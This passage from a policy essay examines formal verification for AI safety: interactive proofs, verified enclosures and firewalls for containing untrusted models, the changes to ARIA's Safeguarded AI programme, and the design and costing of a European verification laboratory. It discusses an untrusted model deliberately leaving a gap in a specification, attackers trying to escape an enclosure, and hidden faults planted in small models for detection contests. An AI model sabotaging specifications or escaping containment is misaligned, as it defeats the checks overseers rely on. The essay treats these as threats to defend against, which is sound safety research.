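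For harder problems, the verifier can ask random questions. If a false answer has at most a 50% chance of passing each question, whatever happened on the earlier ones, its chance of passing 20 is less than one in a million. The model has to give a correct answer with a convincing proof on *most* inputs, but the verifier has to reject false answers on *every* input, however the model behaves. An attacker who picks the inputs can make the model useless, but can't easily make it give a wrong answer that passes. This guarantee is better than the one for debate, which limits only the average error.

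Like a gatekeeper, this approach works with a model of any size, but it requires someone to write the verifier. That is possible for arithmetic or a delivery schedule but not for medical advice. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that are trained instead of written by hand. These could handle more kinds of question, but they can make mistakes, so they can't guarantee that every false answer will be rejected.

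### Did the help come in time?

Critics were wrong about proofs when they said AI wouldn't help with this work soon enough, an objection that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the engineering company Galois found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. In July 2025, Category Labs took four person-weeks to prove by hand that a payment system's users could always cover their fees. The company now thinks agents could do more than 95% of that work. The work on Fermat and the 123 libraries came later.

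The critics have a stronger case on specifications and world models. AI can draft both, but the checker doesn't catch the errors that Tolmach and Klaus describe, so people have to find them. For physical systems, people also have to take measurements. If the proof used to take 80% of the effort and now takes almost none, the project needs about a fifth of the effort it once did, and further progress in proving won't reduce that much. Engineers, regulators and the people who run the equipment have to do the remaining work.

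The model that proved Fermat's last theorem was about as capable as Anthropic's best public models, so AI that can help with proofs arrived at the same time as the systems that people want to contain. A laboratory can still use an untrusted model to prove things about the system that will contain it. But it shouldn't let the same model write the specification, because the model could deliberately leave a gap there, and correct proofs that the system meets the specification wouldn't reveal it.

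### Enclosures, firewalls and infrastructure

The most direct way to use verified software for AI safety is to confine the AI to a compartment that it controls completely but can't leave, as HACMS did with its hackers. A firewall between that compartment and the outside world is a good subject for proof because it has a simple job, which is to pass on messages in a specified format to specified addresses and drop the rest. The rest of the system is harder to verify because a frontier model runs on many graphics processors at once, and their drivers and network equipment contain far more code than seL4's 10,000 lines. Using AI to write the proofs makes it plausible for the first time to verify that code, but somebody would have to specify what all of it should do.

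Verified software would also protect everyone else. AI can find and exploit bugs in ordinary software, and defenders who fix them one at a time will always be behind. A proof rules out a whole class of bugs in a program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and planning from the start how to get people to adopt the verified versions. Britain's research programme on guaranteed safe AI has also turned towards cybersecurity.

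Companies are already doing much of this without a consortium. A public laboratory would add more by writing and auditing the specifications than by producing proofs, which anyone with a capable model can now buy. Specifications are also most valuable when many countries share them.

Verified software still depends on the people who set it up. The seL4 kernel keeps programs apart only if its operators configure it to, and if an operator opens the wrong connection, the kernel will allow it exactly as configured. A verified kernel also doesn't make the AI itself more honest or competent, so people still have to judge any advice the AI sends through a permitted connection.

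## What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme tried and changed

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science, launched a small trial of this research, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its budget is about a five-hundredth of what the Centre for Future Generations proposes spending on a European laboratory over three years. But the original plan covered almost every step a consortium would have to take, from writing specifications to finding an organisation willing to use the result. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has already changed much of it.

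### The 2024 plan

David Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director. Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to show that, in at least one narrow field, an AI behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing methods and cope better when things went wrong. Candidate fields included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, running clinical trials and allocating radio capacity in 5G networks. In an early description of the programme, ARIA promised the kind of guarantee people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

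Dalrymple divided the work into three tracks, each meant to refute a common objection. The scaffolding track was aimed at the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Its teams would build a modelling language, a proof checker and software for experts who aren't mathematicians. Models from different fields had to connect because, for example, an epidemic lockdown also changes electricity demand.

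The machine-learning track was meant to address the objection that an AI trained to provably meet a specification could never compete with ordinary AI. One organisation would adapt existing frontier models to draft world models, reason from them consistently, check plans for safety and train small controllers with verified backups. Another objection was that nobody would use such systems, which the applications track was meant to address. In its August 2024 call for proposals, ARIA set a stretch goal of having an operator rely on one in daily work by 2028.

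Dalrymple chose favourable problems for the test. Scientists had to understand the system already and be able to measure it, small errors couldn't grow out of control, and an existing controller had to offer a fair comparison. The problem was supposed to be hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". A success would therefore have been good evidence that the approach could handle power grids, but weak evidence that it could handle new viruses.

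Dalrymple also hoped a convincing demonstration would lead the main AI developers to agree to use their strongest models only behind gatekeepers. He judged that they could rationally agree only if the method would be ready within 15 years and would deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

| Work | What the money was for | Planned sum |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5m in the first year |
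| Software | Turning the theory into tools, with interfaces for people | £14.2m |
| Social research | Deciding which risks are acceptable, and who decides | £3.4m, then £1m |
| Machine learning, proposals | Up to five teams writing detailed plans | £1m |
| Machine learning, main award | One non-profit organisation doing all the research | £18m |
| Applications, first phase | About ten teams studying what users need | £5.4m |
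| Applications, second phase | Two to four teams building products | £8.2m or £8.4m |

The theory and software figures come from Innovate UK's notices for those calls. The other figures come from ARIA's own documents, including its call for social research (ARIA, 2024). The last row has two figures because ARIA gave £8.4 million in the summary of its call and £8.2 million in the main text. The planned sums total about £55 million. The rest of the budget presumably covered later years of theory and the cost of running the programme.

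### Stopping the machine-learning track

In April 2025 ARIA offered teams money to spend three and a half months planning the machine-learning organisation, but warned them that it might not award the main grant. In June 2025 it opened the competition for the £18 million. The winner had to be a British non-profit with excellent security, because methods for making an AI meet any specification would also work for harmful specifications. It also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. Applicants could write up to 40 pages about how they would run the organisation, but only ten about the research.

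ARIA selected no team to run the planned laboratory. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary abilities, so a dedicated laboratory seemed much less valuable. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools instead.

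The decision looks right for finding proofs. Within a year, Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries and helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. A new laboratory with £18 million would have started from models like these and could hardly have outpaced their developers. The case for the decision is weaker for drafting world models, since frontier models can still write a formal description that has little to do with the system it is meant to describe. It is weakest for training controllers that are easy to verify. A better general-purpose model can help with that research, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between a network's accuracy and how much anyone can prove about it, and companies that sell chatbots have little reason to work on that problem.

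Stopping the track also left the rest of the programme without the machine-learning organisation, which was due to approve the requirements for the software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in autumn 2027. Ammann now lists how to maintain the software after the programme ends as an unresolved question.

### A new director and a new purpose

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, in which teams would have built products for physical systems. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme Ammann now runs, this plan assumed that developers might not make risky models openly available, an assumption that turned out to be false.

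Between the November interview and May 2026, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. Existing contracts for the tools did not change. Dalrymple now works on training AI systems to be wise rather than on containing systems that nobody trusts.

Ammann published a new plan in May 2026 to build a free, open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write software, designs and scientific models and prove things about them. A small human team would set the requirements and audit the assumptions. In 2024 the programme aimed to restrict what powerful AI could do. It now concentrates on making society harder to harm, mainly by protecting the things such AI might attack. Ammann says the programme changed because AI advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers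 became less likely.

The programme's first target is cybersecurity. In 2024 ARIA had excluded verified software from its applications call because AI experts already considered it possible and valuable. Choosing it two years later was a defensible retreat from the harder problem of physical systems, since AI had made attacks cheaper and software teams find out much sooner than power companies whether an idea works. Dalrymple's favourite example was a verified firewall for equipment such as water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced private wires.

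In May 2026 Ammann's team offered £20 million for this work. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified software, and one independent "red team" £2–3 million to attack it. The programme includes a red team because a proof can't reveal a gap in its own specification. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving, the red team attacks for a week, and the blue team then reviews the results and chooses its next target.

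Even perfect proofs would not prevent most cybercrime. According to the call, attacks on code alone account for an estimated 30–40% of its worldwide cost, and most of the rest involves methods such as tricking people into giving up their passwords.

The published budgets now add up to £66.5 million, more than the £59 million total. The original sums, without the cancelled product phase, come to £46.5 million, including the £18 million that ARIA moved to the tools. Cybersecurity adds another £20 million. Either ARIA spent less than planned on earlier work, or the new call is funded with money already counted elsewhere.

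### What the projects have produced

The programme has mainly produced theory so far. By August 2026 ARIA had funded 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven had closed. They have produced papers such as Capucci and Myers's work on combining stability proofs, but the long document that should tie the theory together is late. The schedule called for a full specification in September 2026, which would have given the software teams about a year to implement it. Some teams have started without it, but any large change in the theory could force them to redo work.

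The most distinctive piece of software is Kolm, which is both a proof assistant and a database. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects future gains to come from huge numbers of AI agents working together, so the agents need an efficient way to share a very large proof. Kolm checks the proof piece by piece as they build it. Suppose 1,000 agents are working on a proof with 50,000 intermediate theorems, and one agent changes a theorem that 40 others depend on. A system that tracks these dependencies has to recheck only those 41 theorems.

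In the design Ammann describes, each agent would work on its own copy of the database and merge its changes later. The database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof. If two changes clashed, the database would identify the rule they broke, whereas ordinary tools for merging text show only which lines differ. It would also keep failed attempts so other agents and human auditors could see what had been tried.

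Kolm's developers also plan to connect it to Lean. Lean users could use Kolm for individual steps, and Kolm could import theorems that Lean has already checked. Importing them would save a lot of work, but anyone relying on one would have to trust Lean's checker as well as Kolm's. In mid-2026 Dalrymple said Kolm was at a very early stage, with some code on GitHub, and gave no measurements of its speed. Lean is also a strong competitor to Kolm. Anthropic's agents worked together to prove Fermat's last theorem in Lean.

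Other parts of the toolkit are at a similar stage. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) describes geolog, a shared effort by several of the programme's researchers, as having ambitious goals and "some controversial theses". The software laboratory Ink & Switch is contributing to geolog and developing GAIOS, a workspace where people and language models can collaborate on safety-critical tasks. It first described the workspace publicly in *Introducing GAIOS*. In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the laboratory writes of the programme's goals that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome", though it expects the software to be useful anyway.

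The best-documented application is in pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, modelled their processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with industrial partners, but Ammann's account reports neither a system in daily use nor a proved limit on its failures. The first phase paid for studying what users need, and ARIA cancelled the phase that would have paid for products. HASH has also released a database engine and a query language that match many of the toolkit's aims. It had been developing that technology for years, so the programme is only partly responsible for it.

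The cybersecurity projects have no published results yet. ARIA planned to start the first ones on 1 September 2026 but had still not named the teams by 3 December. A later round closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK's notice. All the projects must finish by the end of November 2027. A team that started on time could complete eight cycles, but one that starts in January 2027 will have time for only five.

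### The disputed timetable

Dalrymple first outlined this approach in 2022, under the name "open agency architecture", and predicted that it would take 5 to 10 years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. By his account, many people found this absurdly optimistic, and the AI researcher Connor Leahy expected it to take 30 to 60 years.

The programme's record doesn't settle the dispute. Dalrymple still expects useful tools by the end of 2027, at the early end of his range, but a tool for modelling supply chains is far less than a general method for using advanced AI safely. Leahy's estimate looks too long for the proofs, which AI can now write in days. It could still be right for the models of the physical world, because the work people have to do to measure equipment and audit assumptions won't speed up as much.

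In 2026 Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that even his own dates were now "too late" for the original purpose of preventing anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence. For that, the method would have had to be ready already. This could be true even if the engineering had gone to plan, because the deadline depends on how fast AI advances. He still thinks the method is technically feasible, but no longer expects states and companies to agree to use it.

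Dalrymple now wants the tools to help trustworthy AI systems prove things to one another so that they can cooperate against rogue ones. That requires many trustworthy systems, which the 2024 plan was designed not to need. Ammann assumes less, writing that nobody should trust the agents blindly but that their usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

### Lessons for a larger body

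Each of the 22 teams had its own mathematical language, which left 231 pairs of languages that might need connecting. More money wouldn't have solved the problem of combining their theories. John Baez, who watched from outside, wrote in Azimuth that David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate them all. In late 2025 Dalrymple narrowed the project to a common software core, Myers's framework and some example applications. By Baez's account, all but a few teams left the main project and could then research whatever they liked. Funding many approaches was a reasonable way to start, but a consortium with a hundred teams would face the same problem on a larger scale. It would need to decide early who will choose the common language and when.

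The programme also shows which work a public body should leave to companies. ARIA was right to drop its plan to pay for abilities that AI companies were already developing for their own customers. Its cybersecurity projects could now duplicate companies' work too. Five months after ARIA opened the call for those projects, Anthropic and Theorem announced their proofs for the 123 libraries. ARIA's eight-week cycles are a sensible precaution, because they let a team switch to a harder target within two months if its current one becomes easy. Funding teams to measure equipment and agree on requirements with the people who run it is much safer, since a better model can't do either alone.

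ARIA also benefited from being able to stop. The cancelled award was 31% of the whole budget, but ARIA had committed only £1 million to the proposals that preceded it. It could cancel cheaply because it had split the award into phases and had not signed a contract for the large one. If it had funded a new organisation in 2024, it would have had to break up a staffed laboratory or keep paying for work it considered redundant.

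But ARIA could have tested its reasons more thoroughly. The June 2025 call asked applicants to propose a measure of success for each part of the research, record how well existing tools already did, and predict how much general progress in AI would improve the results. Those answers were directly relevant to whether the track was still needed. In the interview, Dalrymple instead cited METR's measurements of how well models handle long software tasks, which are weak evidence of whether AI can model a power grid or train a controller that a verifier can check. A consortium could test existing tools against each track's own measures of success every few months, and agree in advance on the score at which it would stop funding that track.

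## Designing the consortium

Changing course would cost more for a consortium with hundreds of times ARIA's funding, so it would have to get more of its design right at the start. Its founders would have to decide early whether the laboratory should train frontier models itself or build tools to verify and contain the models that companies train.

### Training models or building tools

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a European laboratory would need to compete with the leading companies. The laboratory would have 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips, on no more than five sites. The equipment would draw 470 megawatts, and the 3,000 staff would cost an average of €500,000 each a year.

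Verification needs much less computing power. A single machine could run one tool on all 3,373 questions in the 2026 verification competition in under six days, even if every question used up its time limit. Writing proofs with AI takes more, but a laboratory can rent models for that. The last column of the table is a rough estimate for a tools laboratory of 500 people, not a published plan. It uses the same cost per person and adds one computer at the price of LUMI-AI, the €388 million machine described in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

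| Cost over three years | Frontier models | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and buildings | €24.5bn | €0.4bn |
| Staff | €4.5bn | €0.75bn |
| Electricity and other running costs | €2.5bn | €0.1bn |
| Test sites and independent attackers | Not listed | €0.25bn |
| Total | €31.5bn | €1.5bn |

Even if the estimate for tools is too low by half, they would cost about a tenth as much as frontier models.

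The two laboratories would also hire different people. A model laboratory would compete for the researchers AI companies want most. A tools laboratory would need some of those researchers, along with proof engineers, control engineers and people who know how a particular pumping station behaves in a cold winter.

Models and verification tools differ even more in the security they need. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights has the whole product, so the laboratory would have to keep out hostile intelligence services. Specifications and proof checkers are more useful in public, where outsiders can find mistakes in them. Some work on tools would still need protection, because a failed proof often shows exactly how to break into a program. The laboratory would have to warn the program's owners before publishing anything.

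There is still a good argument for the laboratory to train its own models. Methods such as penalising loose bounds work only during training, so the laboratory couldn't use them on finished models supplied by a company, and the company could withdraw those models at any time. But the laboratory's own models don't have to be at the frontier. Until verifiers can prove useful limits on the whole of GPT-2, the laboratory could learn most of what it needs from models that cost a few million euros to train. It would therefore be sensible to start by building tools and training small models designed for verification. The founders could buy a large cluster later, once a method that works on small models needs one.

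### Is there anything like a collider?

Physicists went to CERN because it had an accelerator that was unavailable at their home institutions. Verification has no comparable instrument, since a proof checker runs on a laptop and anyone can copy a library of proofs.

A large cluster is a poor substitute, since companies own bigger ones. Its chips would also last only four years on average, by CFG's estimate, so replacing €13 billion of them would cost €3.25 billion a year, more than twice CERN's total annual spending.

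Test sites are a closer parallel to CERN's collider. Researchers need places where they can compare a world model with real equipment and let an untrusted controller fail without hurting anybody, such as an isolated section of a power grid or a disused waterworks. Few universities could afford one, a company that sells chatbots has little reason to build one, and a test site can't be copied as a proof can. But the laboratory would be more like a network than a single central facility, because ten modest sites in different countries would be more useful than one enormous one. Researchers need to know whether a model made for one grid also holds for another.

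A consortium could also maintain a shared library of audited specifications and measured models. Every new member would add to it, but a country that never joined could use whatever the laboratory published, so members would have less reason to stay than members of a collider project have. They would pay mainly for the right to choose which systems the laboratory measured first, and for engineers who knew how to apply the results at home.

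### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

CFG's 2025 blueprint is the most detailed design for a European laboratory. The €30–35 billion would pay for fundamental research, scaling up, applications and hardware. CFG would reserve at least 25% of spending on computing and staff for foundational work, because funding otherwise shifts towards quick results. Its examples include "bounded and verifiable architectures", meaning networks with mathematical guarantees such as provable limits on their outputs, and it names ARIA's programme as one that would fit. The plan does not reserve a fixed share of the money for provable guarantees.

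The research would follow the model of ARPA, now DARPA. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If the plan passed, the director would have five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. Universities and companies across Europe would do the open work. In-house teams would take on projects that were sensitive or needed people to work side by side for years.

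CFG would also hire "systems engineers" to look for connections between programmes and for uses of their results. DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. They would be especially valuable for work on guarantees, where each team's proof has to fit the next team's model, and they could have helped ARIA's theory teams.

Representatives of the member states would sit on the governing board, with votes partly weighted by how much each state had paid. They would appoint the executive director and decide strategy but stay out of daily work. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on releasing its models. None of these bodies would approve specifications. A laboratory that offers guarantees would need a body to do this, and it should be independent of the teams that write the proofs, since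 a team under pressure can finish sooner by proving something weaker.

Full members would come from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as natural founders from outside. They would have votes and access to sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and join only the less sensitive programmes. The blueprint reserves full membership for states that trust one another. This is a reasonable way to protect valuable models, but it gives up some of the benefit of proofs, which are most useful between states that lack that trust. A laboratory could recover part of this benefit by letting anyone run its checkers, including states it would never admit.

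CFG recommends setting up the consortium as a Joint Undertaking, a body under EU law that can take money from the EU, member states and companies. A treaty like CERN's would take years, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Countries outside the EU can take part through the EU's research programmes, as Britain does in EuroHPC.

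Programmes would run for five to seven years, but the budget covers only three. CFG acknowledges that the laboratory would need long-term commitments and points to CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years. Without a similar commitment, a director starting a seven-year programme would have money for less than half of it.

### How much failure to expect

CFG argues that the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals. This is a sound attitude to ambitious research, but it affects how many programmes the laboratory should run. Juijn and colleagues suggest running between three and ten at once. If each has a 10% chance of success and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% with three programmes and 65% with ten. A 95% chance would require 29 programmes.

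Research on guarantees has a further problem, because its parts depend on one another. If a certified power controller needs a new modelling language, a better verifier and a set of field measurements, and each has a 50% chance of success, the controller has about a 12% chance. A laboratory can improve these odds by paying two teams to attempt each difficult part in different ways. If the attempts are independent, each part's chance rises to 75% and the controller's to 42%. This doubles the cost of those parts but more than triples the chance of a result. A founder should also choose parts that are useful on their own, such as good field measurements, which help the grid operator even if the verifier never works.

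### One laboratory among many, or the only one

The blueprint would add a competitor to the existing companies. Miles Brundage's scenario would merge the leading efforts into one secure project. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems. The consortium would focus on safety, be highly secure and jointly funded, and share its benefits among its members. The paper deliberately does not address whether states would agree to a moratorium.

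A monopoly would make guarantees much easier to insist on. A company that puts its model behind a gatekeeper loses customers to competitors that don't, but a sole developer would have no competitors. It could also wait for a proof. But one organisation would then control the most powerful technology in the world, and a mistake in its specifications would affect everyone. The members would also need to detect secret training elsewhere, and proofs about the consortium's own systems wouldn't help with that.

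Brundage's version lies between the two. A merged project would have the best models and fewer rivals, so it could give verification researchers access from the first day of training. But it would also inherit methods, staff and investors that several companies had chosen without verification in mind. Of these designs, the blueprint gives the least control over other developers and is by far the easiest to start. A tools laboratory would be even easier to start, because no company would have to stop, merge or hand over its weights. It could also support either of the more ambitious designs if states later agreed on one.

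### What a quarter of the budget would buy

The foundational share, a quarter of the €30–35 billion, would be €7.5–8.75 billion over three years. That is more than a hundred times ARIA's £59 million (about €70 million). It is also at least €2.5 billion a year, well above CERN's annual spending. But it is small compared with company spending, since a year's share is less than 4% of Microsoft's $80 billion infrastructure plan for 2025.

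The comparison with ARIA exaggerates what researchers on guarantees would gain, because most of the money is for computers. If the laboratory split a quarter of its staff, 750 people, equally among the three kinds of foundational work that CFG lists (interpretability, verifiable architectures and reliable reasoning), 250 would work on guarantees. Their salaries would cost €375 million over three years, about five times ARIA's whole budget. That would still be an enormous increase for a small field. Hiring them quickly would take many of them from the universities that train new researchers, so the laboratory would also have to pay for doctoral places.

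A tools laboratory doesn't have to match Microsoft's spending, because companies spend that money on training and running models. It only has to spend more than they do on measuring equipment and auditing specifications, which takes much less money.

### A programme in four stages

No published plan puts the necessary work in order, though several lists of problems exist. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* ends with a list of challenge problems. The verification competition publishes new problems every year, and the Alignment Research Center has a contest on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. The sequence in the table is a synthesis, and its thresholds are suggestions that a consortium would need to adjust.

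| Stage | Test of success | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software enclosure | Attackers with full control inside it fail to get out in six months | A company sells an equally good one, or escapes keep coming through hardware that nobody can verify |
| Certified controller at one physical site | It runs the site for a year within proven limits and costs less than the old controller | After two rounds of new measurements, the site still leaves the range the model allows |
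| Reusable world models | A team in another country adapts the model with a quarter of the original work | The third site takes as much work as the first |
| Bounds on a general-purpose model | A proof covers all of a small language model, or a method finds hidden faults that testing misses | Neither happens within three years |

The laboratory should build the enclosure first because it will want untrusted models to help with everything else. A good starting specification would be Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, plus a clause limiting what an intruder with a stolen password can do. To test the enclosure, the laboratory should give attackers the source code and let them start inside, as in DARPA's helicopter trial, but it should also let them attack the hardware. An escape through a faulty memory chip would count as a failure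 even if every proof were valid. The test should also measure speed, because most operators would accept a delay of about 10%, like seL4's in passing messages, but few would accept a model that ran at half speed.

For the physical site, CFG lists an AI that would manage a continent's renewable power grid, coordinating millions of devices within milliseconds. That is far too large for a first project. A district heating system would be better, because it changes slowly, has a safe state to return to and already has a controller for comparison. A year of operation wouldn't prove the controller safe, since 365 days without a failure show only that it probably fails on fewer than 0.8% of days. The year would be a much better test of the world model. One reading a second would give about 31.5 million chances to catch the site outside the range the model allows. Consecutive readings are closely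 correlated, so they would be far weaker evidence than 31.5 million independent trials, but they would cover every season and most ordinary faults.

The laboratory should also count how often the gatekeeper blocks commands that experienced operators know to be safe. Otherwise, engineers could pass the test with ranges so wide that the gatekeeper blocks almost everything.

Whether a consortium is worth having depends on the third stage, and on how much less work each later system takes than the first. Suppose the first heating system takes 40 person-years to measure, model and audit. If each later one takes ten, ten systems take 130 person-years instead of 400. If each later one takes 35, they take 355, and the 11% saving would hardly pay for a central office, so countries might as well hire their own engineers. The people who adapt the model should not be the ones who built it, because builders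 know things that aren't in the documentation.

The last stage doesn't depend on the others, so a small team could start on it immediately. Researchers would try to combine existing proofs about single layers of GPT-2 into a proof about the whole model. At the same time, organisers could train 100 small models and hide a fault in half of them that appears on one input in a million. Teams would try to identify the faulty models, using the weights and a computing budget too small to find the fault by testing. Someone who guessed would classify 65 or more of the models correctly less than once in 500 attempts, so a score of 65 would be good evidence that a method had found something. That would justify spending more on the method, although it wouldn't establish a bound on any model's behaviour.

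Most of the budget should go to the two middle stages, which take years of measurement that few others will pay for. Companies already pay for verified software, and nobody yet knows how to spend a large sum well on the last stage.

### What Europe had set up by December 2026

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed in 2024 a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The initiative that exists so far, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is more modest. It gives scientists better access to AI but doesn't set up a laboratory to make AI safer. In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to support RAISE with models, computing time, software, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation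 among the first to pledge help.

Planned spending on computing is larger. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. The total of €30 billion is close to the blueprint's budget, but only about €1 billion had been committed, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. A gigafactory also has no research programme of its own, and its customers decide how to use the chips they rent.

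The closest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven states launched on 2 December 2026. Its purpose is similar to that of the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission announced in 2025 to bring Europe's leading developers together. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founders. They plan an open, non-profit laboratory for research that takes too long for venture capital and too much computing power for universities. It will start with just over €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of that over five years. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

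The member states also plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night, compared with 400,000 in the costing by Juijn and colleagues. EFAI has roughly a fiftieth of the blueprint's annual budget. It can't compete with the largest companies by doing the same things on a smaller scale. Its founders seem to accept this, since they say they want to go beyond large language models.

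None of these European projects appears to have set money aside for provable guarantees. The Élysée justifies EFAI by citing talent, open science, new companies and technological sovereignty, which neither require work on guarantees nor exclude it. ARIA, outside the EU, is still the main public funder of this work.

EFAI could change that cheaply. Its first €1 billion would roughly cover the staff and test sites of the 500-person tools laboratory for three years, and the promised GPU time would replace the supercomputer. Its founders are unlikely to spend everything on verification, but a quarter would be €250 million, between three and four times ARIA's budget. They are still setting up the legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a form the EU created for joint digital projects. Writing such a share into the statutes now would be much easier than taking the money from other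 programmes in 2029.

### Buying chips and hiring people

Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls late infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU. The 200,000 superchips in their plan were supposed to make Europe competitive by 2026, but in December 2026 no such cluster exists, and anyone ordering the same chips today would be buying a 2024 design. LUMI-AI, ordered in August 2026, costs slightly less than the €400 million ceiling CFG gives for a single EU "AI factory", so even a purchase without delays under those rules produces a machine of modest size.

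Delays would hurt a tools laboratory less, because its progress doesn't depend on having the newest chips. But getting permission to connect an experimental controller to a heating system could take longer than buying a computer, since the operator, its insurer and a regulator would all have to agree. Founders should start those negotiations before they choose a director.

Pay is a harder problem, because AI companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. A Joint Undertaking may set its own salaries, but EuroHPC chose to apply restrictive EU staff rules. The European Court of Auditors found that it had 36 employees at the end of a recruitment drive that missed its target. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrators and the rarity of the experts it needed. CFG cites EuroHPC as an example of a fast start, so a quick legal launch evidently doesn't ensure adequate staffing.

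Researchers may join a consortium for reasons besides money. Reddel and Pataki point out that the British and American AI safety institutes hired Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, whose presence then helped to attract others. Public bodies can also offer freedom to publish and problems that companies neglect. These attractions should work better for verification than for training frontier models, where researchers want the largest clusters, which companies have. A consortium could also second engineers from grid operators and water companies. The engineers would keep their jobs at home and take the methods back with them.

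### Secrecy and open publication

CFG would make openness the rule and treat unexplained secrecy as a possible reason to end a programme. The laboratory would publish its early models freely, share more dangerous ones only with licensed companies, and run the most dangerous itself so that customers could use them without holding the weights.

Guarantees are hard to verify under this scheme because a member state needs a neural network's weights to check a proof about it, and the laboratory may have to keep those weights secret. Cryptography offers a partial solution. Some tools can produce evidence that a program ran correctly on secret data. A laboratory could run its proof checker inside such a tool and publish evidence that the checker had accepted a proof about the network with a particular digital fingerprint. Outsiders could then confirm the result without seeing the weights. But these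 tools are far too slow for large networks, and everyone would have to trust the tool as well as the checker.

Auditors need to read a world model's assumptions, but a saboteur could use an accurate model of a power grid to work out which lines to cut. The laboratory could publish the general form of the model and the method for measuring a site, and leave the site's figures with the operator and the national regulator. Foreign members would then have to trust that regulator's audit or send inspectors.

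### The pull towards competitiveness

A public laboratory is most likely to fail at this task by achieving commercial goals instead. CFG requires its laboratory to improve Europe's economic competitiveness "from day one", but foundational research may not bring benefits for ten years. Reddel and Pataki insist that trustworthy AI must remain the overarching goal, but they also promise a share of a multi-trillion-euro market and suggest paying dividends to participating governments and companies. Shareholders who expect dividends are unlikely to support slow research, such as a four-year study of hot-water pipes.

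European leaders talk in the same terms. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that President Macron spoke of a race Europe could win when eight large European groups pledged in December 2026 to work together on AI. Companies are providing most of EFAI's initial cash. CFG would give companies only an advisory role for this reason, though a company that supplies most of a laboratory's money can influence it by hesitating to renew its contribution.

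The 25% reserve does not guarantee funding for proofs, because CFG's definition of foundational work includes reducing the false statements that chatbots make. Every AI company already wants that, and it produces visible results within months. A director could spend the entire reserve on such projects without breaking the rule. The board that oversees the mission could object, but it has only advisory power.

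A narrower rule would be harder to evade. The founding agreement could reserve a sum for named guarantees, such as a proven limit on what a heating controller can do, and release each part only when an outside team had confirmed the previous result. If work on one guarantee stopped, the leftover money would go to another on the list or back to the members, so that nobody inside the laboratory would gain by declaring verification hopeless. The agreement would need a way to update the list, because some guarantees will turn out to be easy to prove and companies will prove others first. The body that approves specifications could decide on each change and explain it publicly. This arrangement would make the laboratory slower to respond to new opportunities, which is a real drawback in a field that changes every few months.

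## Getting companies and states to use guaranteed systems

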